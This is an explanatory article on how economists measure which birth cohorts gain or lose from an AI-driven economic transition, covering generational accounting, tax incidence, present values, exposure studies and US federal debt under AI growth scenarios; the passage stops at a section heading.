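# Measuring who gains and who pays in an AI transition across generations

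## Cohorts, present values and incidence

An AI transition is the years or decades in which artificial intelligence spreads through an economy and wages, profits, prices and public budgets adjust. How much people gain or lose depends on when they were born, what work they do and where they live. Economists measure these differences with two main tools. Generational accounting estimates what people born in a given year will pay to government over the rest of their lives, minus what they will receive. Incidence analysis traces who is better or worse off after prices and wages have changed.

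Three hypothetical people live in the United States in the same year of an AI boom. Output is growing faster than forecasters expected, and share prices have jumped. The first person is 25 and looking for a first office job. The second is 45, has worked for an insurer for fifteen years, and has a mortgage and some retirement savings. The third is 65, has just retired, and lives on a pension fund and Social Security, the federal old-age pension. The boom affects them through six channels.

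| Channel | The 25-year-old | The 45-year-old | The 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Forty years of pay still to come | Twenty years of pay, from skills that may lose value | None |
| Hiring | Needs firms to open junior posts | Matters after a layoff | None |
| Returns on savings | Owns little; buys shares at boom prices | Some shares, and a mortgage | Gains or loses at once as share and bond prices move |
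| Prices | Cheaper services, perhaps dearer housing | The same, but already owns a house | Cheaper services; care may stay costly |
| Taxes and benefits | Pays tax for decades before drawing a pension | Pays tax, then draws a pension that reflects higher wages | Draws a pension that follows consumer prices |
| Inheritance | May receive, late | May receive soon | May leave more, or less |

The pension entries reflect how US law sets Social Security benefits. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) explains that a new retiree's benefit is tied to wages, so it rises with productivity, but after that it rises only with prices. People already drawing Social Security therefore get no share of AI growth through their benefits. Share prices, by contrast, can rise today on growth that has not happened yet.

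Which age group fares better is in dispute. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied US payroll records and found young workers doing worse in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Goldman Sachs analysts expect roughly the reverse, according to Semafor's *Youth projected to fare better than old over AI disruptions* (2026). They think workers under 30 can change careers more easily and that older workers may lose the most earnings. Both could be right, since the payroll records cover what has happened so far and the bank's note is a forecast of who will adapt.

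### Cohorts and age groups

A birth cohort is everyone born in the same year or span of years, followed through life. An age group is everyone in a given age range at a given date. The 22–25-year-olds in the payroll study are an age group, so a worker who was 24 in November 2022 had left it by June 2026, and new graduates had joined.

Most charts of income by age compare different age groups at one time, so they can be badly wrong as a guide to how a 25-year-old's income will change. *Age-Income Dynamics over the Life Course* (Denton, Spencer and Yip, 2019) cites 51 years of US survey data in which, each year, median household income rises with age up to 45–54 and then falls. In 1940, workers near the end of their careers earned about 60% more than new entrants. Using census data, *The College Premium Rollercoaster and the Rebound of Lifetime Wage Growth* (Fonseca, Lalé and colleagues, 2025)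 finds that the real wages of men who entered work in 1940 had tripled by the 1970s.

The gap is mostly growth. If wages at every age rise by a rate g each year and the age pattern keeps its shape, then over thirty years

cohort ratio = snapshot ratio × (1 + g)^30

For college-educated men, the 1940 snapshot ratio was 1.63 and the cohort ratio was 3.17, a difference consistent with wage growth of about 2.2% a year. If AI added half a percentage point to yearly wage growth, someone who is 25 now would earn about 16% more at age 55 than otherwise, but a chart of this year's incomes would not show that gain.

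The snapshot can also overstate wage growth. For men without college education who entered work in 1990, the snapshot ratio was 1.73, but their own wages rose only 1.63-fold. Outcomes also differ within cohorts. Between the US cohorts that entered work in 1957 and in 1983, median lifetime earnings fell by 10–19% for men and rose by 22–33% for women, whose earnings started from a very low level. Guvenen, Kaplan and colleagues, in *Lifetime Earnings in the United States over Six Decades*, trace the differences between cohorts to earnings at the start of working life, which is one reason to watch the hiring channel closely.

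### Present value

The three people's gains and losses fall in different years, and adding them up requires a common date. The present value of a stream of sums x₀, x₁, … x_T is

PV = x₀ + x₁/(1 + r) + x₂/(1 + r)² + … + x_T/(1 + r)^T

where r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later sums shrink before anyone adds them up. Suppose the 25-year-old loses $4,000 this year because a job offer comes late, and gains $10,000 at age 55 because AI has made the work more productive (both in today's prices). At 2%, the later gain is worth $5,521 today, so the person is $1,521 ahead. At 5% it is worth $2,314, and the person is $1,686 behind. The sign changes at about 3.1%. Economists call that the break-even value, and how to choose the rate is a long argument of its own.

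A generational account is a present value of this kind, with taxes counted as plus and benefits as minus.

### Who bears a tax, and who keeps a gain

Metcalf and Fullerton (2002), in *The Distribution of Tax Burdens*, distinguish statutory from economic incidence. Statutory incidence is how the law divides the duty to pay a tax. Economic incidence is the change in people's welfare once behaviour and prices have adjusted. US law splits the payroll tax equally between employers and employees, yet on the standard view employees bear all of it, because employers recover their half by paying lower wages. In general, the side of a market that responds less to price bears more of the tax.

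A tax on company profits falls first on shareholders, whose after-tax return drops. Some of them then move money into unincorporated businesses or abroad, bidding up asset prices there until those returns fall too, so investors in general bear part of the tax. With less machinery and fewer buildings per worker at home, productivity and wages fall. Firms may also pass some of the tax on to customers through higher prices. Landowners can bear part of it as well. Gstrein, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Capitalists, Workers and Landlords*, used more than 17,000 changes in German local business taxes and found that each extra percentage point of tax cut commercial property prices by 2% and wages by about 1%.

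To estimate who bears a corporate tax, analysts have to assume how the burden is split between investment income and wages. Tax Policy Center's *Who bears the burden of the corporate income tax?* puts 80% on investment income and 20% on wages for most tax changes, but divides the burden equally for changes that affect only the normal return on investment, such as new depreciation rules. The split affects how much each age group pays. If retired people own 40% of all capital and earn no wages, they bear $32 of every $100 of tax under the first split and $20 under the second, and people of working age bear the rest.

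The category "workers" is also too broad to show who gains. In *Corporate Tax Cuts, Firm Growth, and Workers' Earnings*, Kennedy, Dobridge and colleagues (2026) compared similar firms in the same industry whose tax bills changed by different amounts after the 2017 US corporate tax cut. Pay rose mainly for the highly paid, and 87% of the short-run income gains went to the top tenth of the income distribution. In *Tax Incidence Anomalies*, Benzarti (2024) reviews mounting evidence that, contrary to the textbook rule, who legally pays a tax can affect who bears its burden.

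Incidence also differs between generations. When a government borrows to pay for a benefit, it moves resources from future generations to the current one, though the economist Robert Barro disputed this in 1974, arguing that parents would save more and leave larger bequests to compensate their children.

A gain from AI spreads much as a tax does. An insurer that handles claims more cheaply keeps the saving at first. If its rivals do the same, competition may push premiums down, which would benefit customers of every age. Staff with scarce skills may win raises. The rest goes to shareholders, including the 65-year-old's pension fund.

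### Baseline, exposure and relative effects

Gains and losses are measured against a baseline, the path that the economy and policy would have taken without AI, or without a given policy change. If the 45-year-old's pay rises 3% over five years, they earn more than today, but if it would have risen 8% without AI, they have lost nearly 5% relative to the baseline. Baselines can also include some AI already. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes the official US budget projections, assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (TFP), output per combined unit of labour and capital, over the coming decade. Dynan and colleagues count only effects beyond that, so their figures leave out the part of AI's effect already in the CBO baseline.

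Exposure scores estimate how much of the work in an occupation, sector or region AI could do or assist. Researchers build them from expert judgement, AI models' ratings of job tasks, or records of what people ask chatbots to do. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* describes the scores as conjecture, and cites work by Yin, Vu and Persico showing that scores from language models vary substantially with the model used. A high score doesn't mean workers will lose out. AI may do a translator's work or help a translator take on twice as many clients, and demand for translation may grow as it gets cheaper. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, and held steady or rose where they used it to complement workers.

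Studies of exposure usually compare more exposed workers with less exposed ones, and what comes out is a relative effect. The headline figure from Brynjolfsson and colleagues is of this kind: among 22–25-year-olds, employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in less exposed ones. Quite different histories produce that figure:

| What happened | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | Relative shortfall |
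|---|---|---|---|
| Both fell | −27% | −10% | 19% |
| Only exposed jobs fell | −19% | 0% | 19% |
| Exposed jobs fell, others grew (observed) | −11% | +10% | 19% |
| Only less exposed jobs grew | 0% | +24% | 19% |

The authors publish the levels, so in this case a reader can tell which history took place. Many studies report only the gap.

Knowing the levels still does not reveal what AI did. The lecture slides *From Cross-section to Aggregates* call the difficulty the "missing intercept problem" and set it out for regions and government spending. Rewritten for jobs, let y_i be the change in employment in group i, x_i its exposure, and X the average exposure of all groups:

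y_i = α + βx_i + γX + ε_i

Here β is the effect of a group's own exposure, γ is the effect on every group of AI spreading through the whole economy, α is whatever else affected all groups equally, and ε_i is everything specific to one group. Comparing two groups removes α and γX, because both groups share them. The comparison therefore recovers only β, while the effect on the average group is (β + γ)X. If graduates whom software firms no longer hire take jobs in shops and warehouses, AI raises employment there, and the gap between groups overstates the total loss. If AI makes everyone richer and spending rises, γ is positive, and the total effect may be a gain even though β is negative. If workers with falling incomes spend less everywhere, γ is negative, and the total loss is larger than the gap implies.

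To estimate γ, a researcher needs a model of how the groups affect one another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not build one, and they describe their results as early indicators rather than causal estimates. They see no economy-wide job loss. Total employment in their sample grew about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4%.

### Models in which generations overlap

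Economists usually model the links between age groups with an overlapping-generations model. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes it as a snapshot of an economy with a twenty-something who has no savings, a forty-something who is saving and a retiree who is spending their savings. In each period a new cohort enters, the oldest dies and everyone else ages by one step. The savings of the middle-aged become the machines and software that the next entrants work with, so one cohort's choices set another's wages and returns. Simulating an AI boom in the model gives a lifetime gain or loss for each cohort, which economists often express as a consumption equivalent. A value of 2% means that AI is as good for the cohort as 2% more consumption in every period of life.

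### What exists for AI so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a generational account of AI in the strict sense, at least in English. Such an account would give the present value of each birth cohort's remaining taxes minus benefits, both with and without AI, and would require all cohorts together to cover government spending.

The closest work on the budget side is a set of four scenarios by Dynan and colleagues. In the mildest, TFP grows half a percentage point a year faster than CBO projects and all incomes rise in proportion. The second has the same growth, but the extra income goes to the top fifth. The third adds a 2% fall in the number of workers. In the harshest, TFP growth rises by a full point, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the top fifth. Dynan and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios.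 They calculate federal debt after thirty years and discuss possible responses, but do not divide the result among birth cohorts.

Simulation models represent lifetimes more closely than they represent actual budgets. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), for instance, computes the expected lifetime welfare of the cohort that is young in each period and splits any change into effects on income, the return to savings and length of life. It models life in two stages, work and retirement, so it does not distinguish 45-year-olds from younger workers.

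Payroll studies have the best data but cover the shortest period. They record jobs and pre-tax pay by age group over a few years. To include the 19% shortfall in a generational account, an analyst would have to make assumptions about how long it lasts, how much of it AI caused, and what happens to the taxes and benefits of the people affected.

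## What a generational account measures

The yearly deficit does not show who pays for government and who benefits. If a legislature raises payroll taxes and spends the money on higher pensions, the deficit stays the same, yet retired people gain and younger people lose. Auerbach, Gokhale and Kotlikoff (1991) proposed a measure that captures such shifts in *Generational Accounts*. They calculated an account for each living cohort, then worked out how much of the cost of government is left for people not yet born. Their first estimates covered federal, state and local government in the United States.

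### Building the account

A generational account starts with data from a single year. National statistics give the total of each tax and each transfer (a payment, such as a pension, for which the government gets nothing in return). Household surveys show how the payments vary with age. Suppose a tax raises $1,000 from 200 young people and 150 old people, and each old person pays twice as much as each young person. If a young person pays z dollars, then 200z + 150 × 2z = 1,000, so a young person pays $2 and an old person $4. Auerbach and colleagues do this calculation for every tax and transfer, by age and sex.

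Then they project the payments forward. Sturrock (1995), in *Who Pays and When?*, assessed the method for CBO and gives an example of the usual rule. If a 30-year-old man pays $4,000 in payroll tax this year and productivity grows by 1%, next year's 30-year-old pays $4,040. Where the law already schedules a change, such as a later pension age, the projection includes it. Population forecasts supply the number of people still alive in each year. For the cohort born in year k, seen from year t, the account is

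N(t,k) = Σ T(s,k) × P(s,k) / (1 + r)^(s − t)

The sum runs over every remaining year s of the cohort's life. T(s,k) is the average member's taxes minus transfers in that year, P(s,k) is the number of survivors, and r is the discount rate.

With r at 6% and productivity growth at 0.75%, the 1991 estimates put the account of a newborn boy at $73,700, that of a 25-year-old man at $193,000 and that of a 75-year-old man at −$41,500. The 25-year-old's account is the largest because he is close to his peak taxpaying years, so discounting shrinks his taxes less, not because government treats his generation worst. The 75-year-old paid most of his taxes long ago, and the account leaves those out. Only newborns and the unborn have their whole lives ahead of them, so the method compares those two. Later versions also report a lifetime net tax rate, which is the present value at birth of all taxes minus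 transfers, past and future, divided by the present value at birth of lifetime labour income.

The payments of the unborn come from the government's long-run budget:

Σ N(living cohorts) + Σ N(future cohorts) = PV(government purchases) + net debt

Purchases are what government buys, such as teachers' work, roads and weapons. Interest needs no term of its own, because the debt already equals the present value of the interest and repayments to come. The projections supply everything except the second sum, so that sum is a residual:

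future cohorts' payments = purchases + net debt − living cohorts' payments

Suppose government purchases have a present value of 100, net debt is 30, and living cohorts will pay 70. Future cohorts must then pay 100 + 30 − 70 = 60. If their lifetime incomes have a present value of 200 and they all pay the same rate, that rate is 30%. If today's newborns will pay 20% over their lives, future cohorts face a rate one and a half times as high. Current policy therefore cannot last, and somebody's taxes or benefits will have to change.

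In the 1991 estimates, purchases came to $25.4 trillion, net debt to $0.5 trillion and living cohorts' payments to $21.2 trillion, which left $4.7 trillion for the unborn to pay. A boy born in 1990 faced a bill of $89,500, which was 20.5% more than the newborn of 1989 faced, after adjusting for growth. Small errors matter because the residual is a small difference between large numbers. If living cohorts pay 1% less than forecast, the bill for the unborn rises by about 4.5%.

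### Taxes or borrowing: the labelling argument

Kotlikoff objects to the deficit as a measure because its size depends on how the government labels its payments. Suppose the interest rate is 2%, and a worker pays the government $100 at age 35 and receives $150 at 65. US law calls the first payment a tax and the second a transfer. The government could instead call the $100 a loan from the worker, which grows to $181 in thirty years. At 65 it would repay the $181 and charge an "old-age tax" of $31. The worker would pay and receive the same money on the same dates. The $100 reduces this year's deficit if it is called a tax, but not if it is called a loan, because a loan is not revenue. Sturrock adds a third wording, in which the government borrows $200 and immediately returns $100 as a transfer, raising the deficit by $100.

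On the worker's 65th birthday, official debt is $181 higher under the loan wording than under the tax wording, and so is the worker's account, at +$31 instead of −$150. Because both terms in the identity rise by the same amount, the residual, which is the bill for future cohorts, does not change. The account of a living cohort depends on the wording, as Auerbach and colleagues acknowledge, but the change in that account when policy changes does not.

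The argument is limited, though, because the method itself relies on a label, the line between purchases and transfers. In 1985 the US Department of Commerce reclassified Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, from a purchase to a transfer. By Sturrock's figures, the change reduced measured net taxes in 1991 by $100 billion, about a tenth of the total, without affecting anyone's medical treatment or the deficit.

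Labels also matter legally, because a government can cut a promised pension without defaulting but cannot do the same with a bond repayment. Sturrock, drawing on the economist Willem Buiter and others, concludes that people will react differently to the two promises and that the deficit still matters. The US Social Security reform of 1983 offers some evidence. By Kotlikoff's accounts, it cost workers about $1 trillion in present value. One estimate implies that they would have cut their spending by about $80 billion a year if they had treated this like a loss of private wealth, but there is no clear evidence that they cut it at all.

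### Who makes up the shortfall

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research group, objects that the residual puts the entire adjustment on people not yet born. No legislature would raise taxes steeply on everyone born from now on and spare everyone already alive, so the method overstates the burden on the unborn and understates the burden on the living.

Auerbach and colleagues describe equal treatment of all future cohorts as one of many possible assumptions. They chose it to illustrate the size of the imbalance and do not claim that policy will follow it. Sturrock also reads the accounts as the answer to an "as if" question. That is a fair defence of the method, but it is easy to quote a tax rate of 78% for future cohorts without mentioning the assumption behind it.

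The closing rule is the assumption about who will pay more, or receive less, so that the budget balances. Sturrock tried several rules, each with changes large enough to give future cohorts and newborns the same lifetime rate. The table shows the change in net taxes per person, in thousands of 1991 dollars.

| Change starting in 1991 | Size in first year | Age 70 | Age 30 | Newborn | Future cohorts |
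|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher payroll or labour income taxes | $197bn | 0 | +25 | +9 | −55 |
| Higher capital income taxes | $182bn | +13 | +21 | +6 | −59 |
| Lower Social Security benefits | $109bn | +45 | +11 | +4 | −61 |
| Lower government purchases | $227bn | 0 | 0 | 0 | −64 |

All four rules help people not yet born by similar amounts, but the choice of rule shifts the bill among the living from 30-year-olds to 70-year-olds. A cut to Social Security can be a smaller percentage than the other changes because the programme was growing quickly, so a fixed percentage cut saves more each year.

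### Schools and other public services

The last row of the table shows no loss to any living person from an 18% cut in government purchases. People would lose schooling, policing and roads, but these services don't appear in anyone's account because the method counts who pays for purchases and not who benefits from them.

Generational accounts count payments under Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, as transfers to the patient, but count spending on schools as a purchase for everyone. *Robbing the Cradle?* (Baker, 1995), a critique for the Economic Policy Institute, reclassified schooling as a transfer to the pupils. At a 6% discount rate, this lowered the lifetime net tax rate of future cohorts from 89% to 57%. Crediting a boy born in 1989 with his schooling cut his account from $73,700 to $38,733.

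Sturrock answers that newborns go to school too, so their rate falls by a similar amount and the gap between them and future cohorts might hardly change. The choice therefore greatly affects how heavy the burden looks but has much less effect on the comparison with newborns. There is no workable way to divide the benefits of defence or the courts by age, so Sturrock trusts the accounts most when an analyst changes taxes or transfers and leaves government purchases alone.

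Peter Diamond, a Nobel laureate in economics whom the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities quotes, says generational accounts give "an inadequate picture of intergenerational fiscal relations" because they include what services cost to produce but not their value. He does not think equal net tax rates are by themselves a good test of whether a policy is fair.

The Center also points out that later cohorts will probably be richer, so a higher tax rate need not leave them worse off. The lifetime net tax rate rose from 24% for Americans born in 1900 to 37% for those born in 1990, while lifetime income after tax roughly tripled. But if productivity grows 0.75% a year, a cohort paying 78% would have to be born about 140 years after one paying 37% to have as much left after tax.

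### Who bears each tax

The accuracy of a generational account depends on its assumptions about incidence, or who ultimately bears each tax and benefits from each transfer. The standard assumptions are that workers bear the whole payroll tax, consumers bear business sales taxes, owners of all kinds of wealth share taxes on capital income, and transfers benefit only the people who receive them.

Generational accounts are weakest in how they assign taxes on capital. Older people own most of the capital, so the accounts assign most of these taxes to them. If part of the tax lowers wages, the old pay less than the accounts show and the young pay more. Tax breaks for new investment are even harder to assign. Auerbach and colleagues reason that a tax break for new machines makes old machines worth less, which acts as a hidden tax on the owners of existing capital, who are mostly older. They estimate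 this tax at $609 billion in 1989. Leaving it out raises the extra burden on future cohorts from 20.5% to 33.3%. But Sturrock cites evidence that investment incentives raise the value of existing firms, in which case a new incentive would help older owners at the expense of the young.

The accounts also assume that policy does not affect anyone's income before tax. Sturrock reports experiments by Hans Fehr and Kotlikoff with an overlapping-generations model, in which government borrowing and taxes change saving, wages and returns. The simple accounts came fairly close to the model's results for most living cohorts, but for some policies they captured only 75% of the effect on newborns and 35% of the effect on cohorts far in the future.

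### Discount rates, growth and health costs

Sturrock recalculated the lifetime net tax rates with different discount and productivity growth rates. Each cell gives the rate for newborns, then the rate for future cohorts, using the middle population forecast.

| Discount rate | Growth 0.25% | Growth 0.75% | Growth 1.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 28% / 60% | 26% / 49% | 25% / 41% |
| 6% | 40% / 94% | 37% / 78% | 34% / 63% |
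| 9% | 47% / 154% | 43% / 126% | 39% / 103% |

The rate for future cohorts runs from 36% to 164% when the low and high population forecasts are included, and the gap between future cohorts and newborns runs from 12 to 116 percentage points. Baker's estimates for future cohorts are 37% at a discount rate of 2%, 49% at 3%, 89% at 6% and 166% at 9%, though a rate above 100% is impossible to pay.

The discount rate matters so much because unpaid debt grows at that rate in the accounts. A debt of 30 left for fifty years becomes about 132 at 3% and 553 at 6%, while the incomes that must eventually pay it grow at the same pace under either rate. The US government was borrowing at a real rate of about 3%, so the actual debt would have grown more slowly than the accounts imply. Auerbach and colleagues defend a higher rate as one way to allow for risk, since an uncertain tax hurts more than its average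 amount suggests if taxes tend to rise when times are bad. They give no way to measure that risk, and Baker notes that the economist Robert Haveman found the case for 6% inadequate. Sturrock credits Haveman and Buiter, among others, with many of the points about discounting, fixed incomes and missing services.

The 1991 paper reported that its main result barely depended on these choices. The extra burden on future cohorts was 20.5% at a discount rate of 6% and 21.6% at 3%. Later accounts found a far larger gap, and health care explains a good part of the difference. The 1991 projection assumed Medicare would grow in line with the economy. When Auerbach and colleagues assumed it would grow two percentage points faster for twenty years, the extra burden rose to 42.7%.

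Later accounts used official forecasts of rapidly rising medical costs. Baker shows that, under these forecasts, a middle-income family of four would spend 97% of its income on health care in 2030. When he assumes that medical prices rise only as fast as other prices, his rate for future cohorts drops from 89% to 59%. Sturrock makes a milder change, assuming that costs per patient grow with productivity after 2004, and this narrows the gap between future cohorts and newborns by about 15 points.

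In all 27 of Sturrock's combinations, future cohorts pay more than newborns. He concludes that policy at the time was unsustainable, even though the size of the problem was very uncertain. Baker's best counterexample is his estimate that the same method, applied just after the Second World War, would have shown future cohorts facing a rate of over 71%. Their taxes never came near that, because inflation exceeded the average interest rate on the debt from 1945 to 1980. Sturrock agrees that interest rates stayed below growth for much of that time, but thinks a policy that depends on such luck is a gamble.

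### Gifts, bequests and National Transfer Accounts

Generational accounts also leave out the money that families move between generations. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities gives the example of a permanent cut in Social Security. The cut lowers the net tax rate of the unborn, but some of those future workers will have to help their parents out of their own pay. How much families adjust is uncertain. The few studies that Sturrock found suggest that an extra dollar of Social Security does little to change what relatives give each other, but that public spending on schools and nursing homes does replace some family support.

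Baker points out that future Americans will inherit the government's bonds as well as the taxes that pay the interest on them. He writes that if a Martian scattered new government bonds over the country, some people would become richer and others poorer, but the nation's wealth would not change. On this view, the debt mainly redistributes within a generation. Sturrock replies that borrowing takes savings that would otherwise have gone into productive assets, so future generations may inherit "the mortgage instead of the house". Baker thinks the evidence for that effect is thin. They disagree about how much investment government borrowing displaces, and a generational account cannot settle this because it takes income as given.

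National Transfer Accounts, a system that the economists Ronald Lee and Andrew Mason developed with research teams in many countries, add the family. For people of each age, they measure the gap between consumption and labour income, and then show what fills it:

consumption − labour income = net public transfers + net private transfers + (asset income − saving)

For a 10-year-old who consumes $20,000 a year and earns nothing, National Transfer Accounts would include both the $12,000 spent on public schooling and the $8,000 the parents pay, whereas a standard generational account would include neither. National Transfer Accounts are normally snapshots of age groups in one year, so an analyst has to link many years together or project them forward to get the lifetime position of a birth cohort.

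### Later estimates

The headline results have varied widely, partly because the accounts cover different things.

| Estimate | Coverage | Newborns | Future cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auerbach and colleagues, 1991 | All US government, males | $73,700 | $89,500 |
| Sturrock, 1995 | All US government | 37% | 78% |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, 2011 | US federal government only | 6% | 10% |

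The IMF figures, as reported by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, rest on CBO's 2010 projections and assume that the 2001 and 2003 tax cuts would expire, as the law then required. Congress later extended most of those cuts, but it limited other spending, and health costs slowed. The Center thought an update would probably show still lower rates. None of these numbers include the pandemic borrowing of 2020 and 2021 or the tax laws of 2017 and 2025, so they don't describe the budget that AI is now affecting.

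The closest regular measure to a generational account in Europe is the European Commission's S2 indicator, which estimates how much a country must permanently improve its yearly budget balance to meet its long-run budget constraint. In the Commission's 2015 report, 10 of 26 member states needed an improvement of more than 3% of GDP. S2 uses the same budget identity as a generational account but does not divide the shortfall among cohorts.

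### Applying the account to AI

Sturrock's table shows roughly how faster growth changes the accounts. At a 6% discount rate, raising productivity growth from 0.75% to 1.25% cuts the rate for future cohorts from 78% to 63%, but the rate for newborns only from 37% to 34%. The mildest AI scenario from Dynan and colleagues has the same half-point boost. But Sturrock's figures describe the budget of the early 1990s and assume that purchases eventually grow as fast as productivity, which is as much a policy choice as a forecast.

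A shift in income from wages to profits would affect a generational account through taxes. Payroll tax receipts would fall and capital income tax receipts would rise, moving some of the tax bill from workers to older owners of shares. The standard method holds the relative earnings of each age group fixed, so young workers' losses from a drop in entry-level hiring would appear only if an analyst adjusted those earnings.

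Even then, the account would contain only the part of each gain or loss that passes through the budget:

| Channel | Inside the account | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Income and payroll taxes on pay | Pay after tax |
| Hiring | Lost taxes, unemployment benefits | Lost pay and experience |
| Returns on savings | Taxes on capital income | Returns after tax, most of a rise in share prices |
| Prices | Sales taxes, the cost of what government buys | Cheaper or dearer goods for households |
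| Taxes and benefits | All taxes and cash or health benefits | The value of public services |
| Inheritance | Estate taxes | The inheritance itself |

This can make a loss look like a gain. Suppose AI lowers a young worker's lifetime earnings from $1,000,000 to $900,000 in present value, and the worker's net tax rate is 37%. The worker is $63,000 worse off after tax, but the worker's account falls from $370,000 to $333,000, which on its own looks like a $37,000 benefit. The lifetime net tax rate doesn't show the loss either, because it stays at 37%. The government also loses $37,000 in revenue, which the unborn will have to make up under the standard closing rule.

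Auerbach and colleagues show where the missing part belongs. Over a cohort's remaining life, in present value,

consumption = current wealth + future earnings + net gifts and inheritances − N

where N is the generational account. For the young worker, future earnings fall by $100,000 and N falls by $37,000, so consumption falls by $63,000. For a 65-year-old shareholder in an AI boom, most of the change would be in current wealth. To find out whether a cohort gains from AI, an analyst has to estimate all four terms on the right.

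## The baseline: what "current policy" means when AI raises growth

Of these four terms, the account N depends most on what governments will do, and a richer country can choose a larger government. The small budget from the previous section shows how much that choice matters. Purchases were 100, net debt was 30 and living cohorts paid 70, so future cohorts had to pay 60, or 30% of their lifetime incomes of 200. Suppose AI raises those incomes to 250, and living cohorts pay 75 because many of them earn more too. If purchases stay at 100, future cohorts pay 100 + 30 − 75 = 55, or 22% of their incomes. If purchases grow in proportion to those incomes, to 125, future cohorts pay 80, or 32%.

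The same AI boom cuts the tax rate of the unborn by 8 points or raises it by 2, and one assumption about purchases decides which. Let θ measure how far purchases keep up with incomes, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Then

rate for future cohorts = (100 + 25θ + 30 − 75) / 250 = 22% + θ × 10%

The rate stays at 30% when θ is 0.8, that is, when purchases grow by 20% and incomes by 25%. At higher values of θ the rate rises, because living cohorts pay only 7% more and the residual method assigns the rest of the cost to people not yet born. Even at 32%, the unborn are better off than without AI, although a comparison of tax rates alone would show a loss. They keep 170 after tax instead of 140, and they have more public services.

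### Current law and current policy

Forecasters have to make this choice for every tax and programme. CBO (2026) projects what would happen if "laws governing taxes and spending generally remained unchanged". On that basis, federal debt held by the public rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036 and 175% in 2056. Auerbach and Gale (2026), in *An Update on The Federal Budget Outlook*, compare this with a "current policy" path in which Congress extends the temporary tax cuts in the 2025 tax act instead of letting them expire.

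Current law does not settle every assumption in CBO's projections. It sets no amount for discretionary spending, which Congress votes on each year, so CBO assumes that this spending rises with inflation for ten years and, after a five-year transition, with GDP. CBO's main projection departs from the law on Social Security. The retirement trust fund runs out of reserves in 2032, according to AEI, a Washington think tank, and the law would then limit benefits to what the programme's revenue can cover. CBO assumes full payment and treats limited benefits as a separate scenario.

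The baseline also changes between editions. In 2023, CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* put debt at 181% of GDP in 2053. In 2025, CBO projected 156% for 2055, and in 2026 it projected 175% for 2056. These swings of about 20 points are half as large as the gain economists now attribute to a sizeable AI boom. No change in AI's assumed effect was big enough to explain them.

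Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), defines unchanged policy differently. Its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) holds most taxes and spending constant as a share of GDP, apart from the effects of an ageing population. The two sets of rules compare as follows.

| Item | CBO, United States | OBR, United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| State pensions | Starting pension follows wages, later increases follow prices | "Triple lock": the highest of price rises, earnings growth and 2.5% |
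| Day-to-day public services | Prices for ten years, later GDP | Constant share of GDP, apart from ageing and cost pressures |
| Most other cash benefits | No response to faster growth | Follow earnings, though the law mostly says prices |
| Income tax thresholds | Follow prices, or fixed in dollars | Follow earnings, though the legal default is prices |

These rules have a large effect on spending even without AI. British welfare spending other than the state pension stays near 6% of GDP over fifty years if payments follow earnings, and falls to about 3% if they follow prices. Under the OBR's baseline rules, total spending before interest rises from 40% of GDP in 2030–31 to 49% in 2075–76. Linking those welfare payments to prices would remove two-fifths of that increase.

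The rules also determine how faster growth affects the budget. When benefits and services follow GDP, their cost rises as fast as revenue during a boom, and the main relief is that existing debt shrinks relative to the economy. When they follow prices, spending on them also shrinks relative to the economy.

### Federal debt in four AI scenarios

Dynan and colleagues apply the American rules, with one change, to their four scenarios. In the first, TFP in the private non-farm economy grows by 1.6% a year, compared with 1.1% in CBO's projection. That part of the economy is about three-quarters of GDP, so the faster TFP growth directly adds 0.38 percentage points to annual GDP growth. Higher productivity also attracts investment, and after thirty years GDP is 16% higher than it would otherwise have been. Federal debt is then about 136% of GDP instead of 175%.

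Four channels produce this 39-point improvement. Revenue rises slightly faster than GDP because incomes move into higher tax brackets, but the difference is only 0.14% of GDP after three decades. Spending grows more slowly than GDP. Existing debt stays the same in dollars, so it shrinks relative to GDP. Interest rates rise, which offsets part of the gain. About 30 of the 39 points come from spending, 2 from revenue, and 7 from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt.

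| Scenario | Extra TFP growth, points a year | Who receives the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Fall in debt, points of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Everyone, in proportion | +16% | 39 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Top fifth | +16% | 49 |
| 3, with 2% fewer workers | 0.5 | Top fifth | +16% | 49 |
| 4, with 6% fewer workers | 1.0 | Capital owners in the top fifth | +35% | 49 |
| 4, alternative | 1.0 | Top fifth, through both pay and capital | +35% | 94 |

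The budget improves more when the gains go to the rich. The top fifth of households pays 25.9% of its income in federal taxes, against 20.6% for all households, so the government collects more from each extra dollar. More people also stay poor enough to qualify for Medicaid, and Dynan and colleagues assume that Medicaid savings are a third smaller than in the first scenario, but the debt still falls by an extra 10 points. Four-fifths of households gain nothing when the rich get the gains, so a fall in federal debt is a poor guide to how most members of any cohort are doing.

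The third scenario has the same debt result as the second because of its assumptions. AI puts about 3 million people out of work at any one time, but Dynan and colleagues assume that others make up the lost work, perhaps by working longer hours, so GDP does not change. They also leave out the extra benefits that jobless people would claim. If nobody made up the lost work, GDP would be lower and debt would fall by less.

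### Which cohorts fall behind

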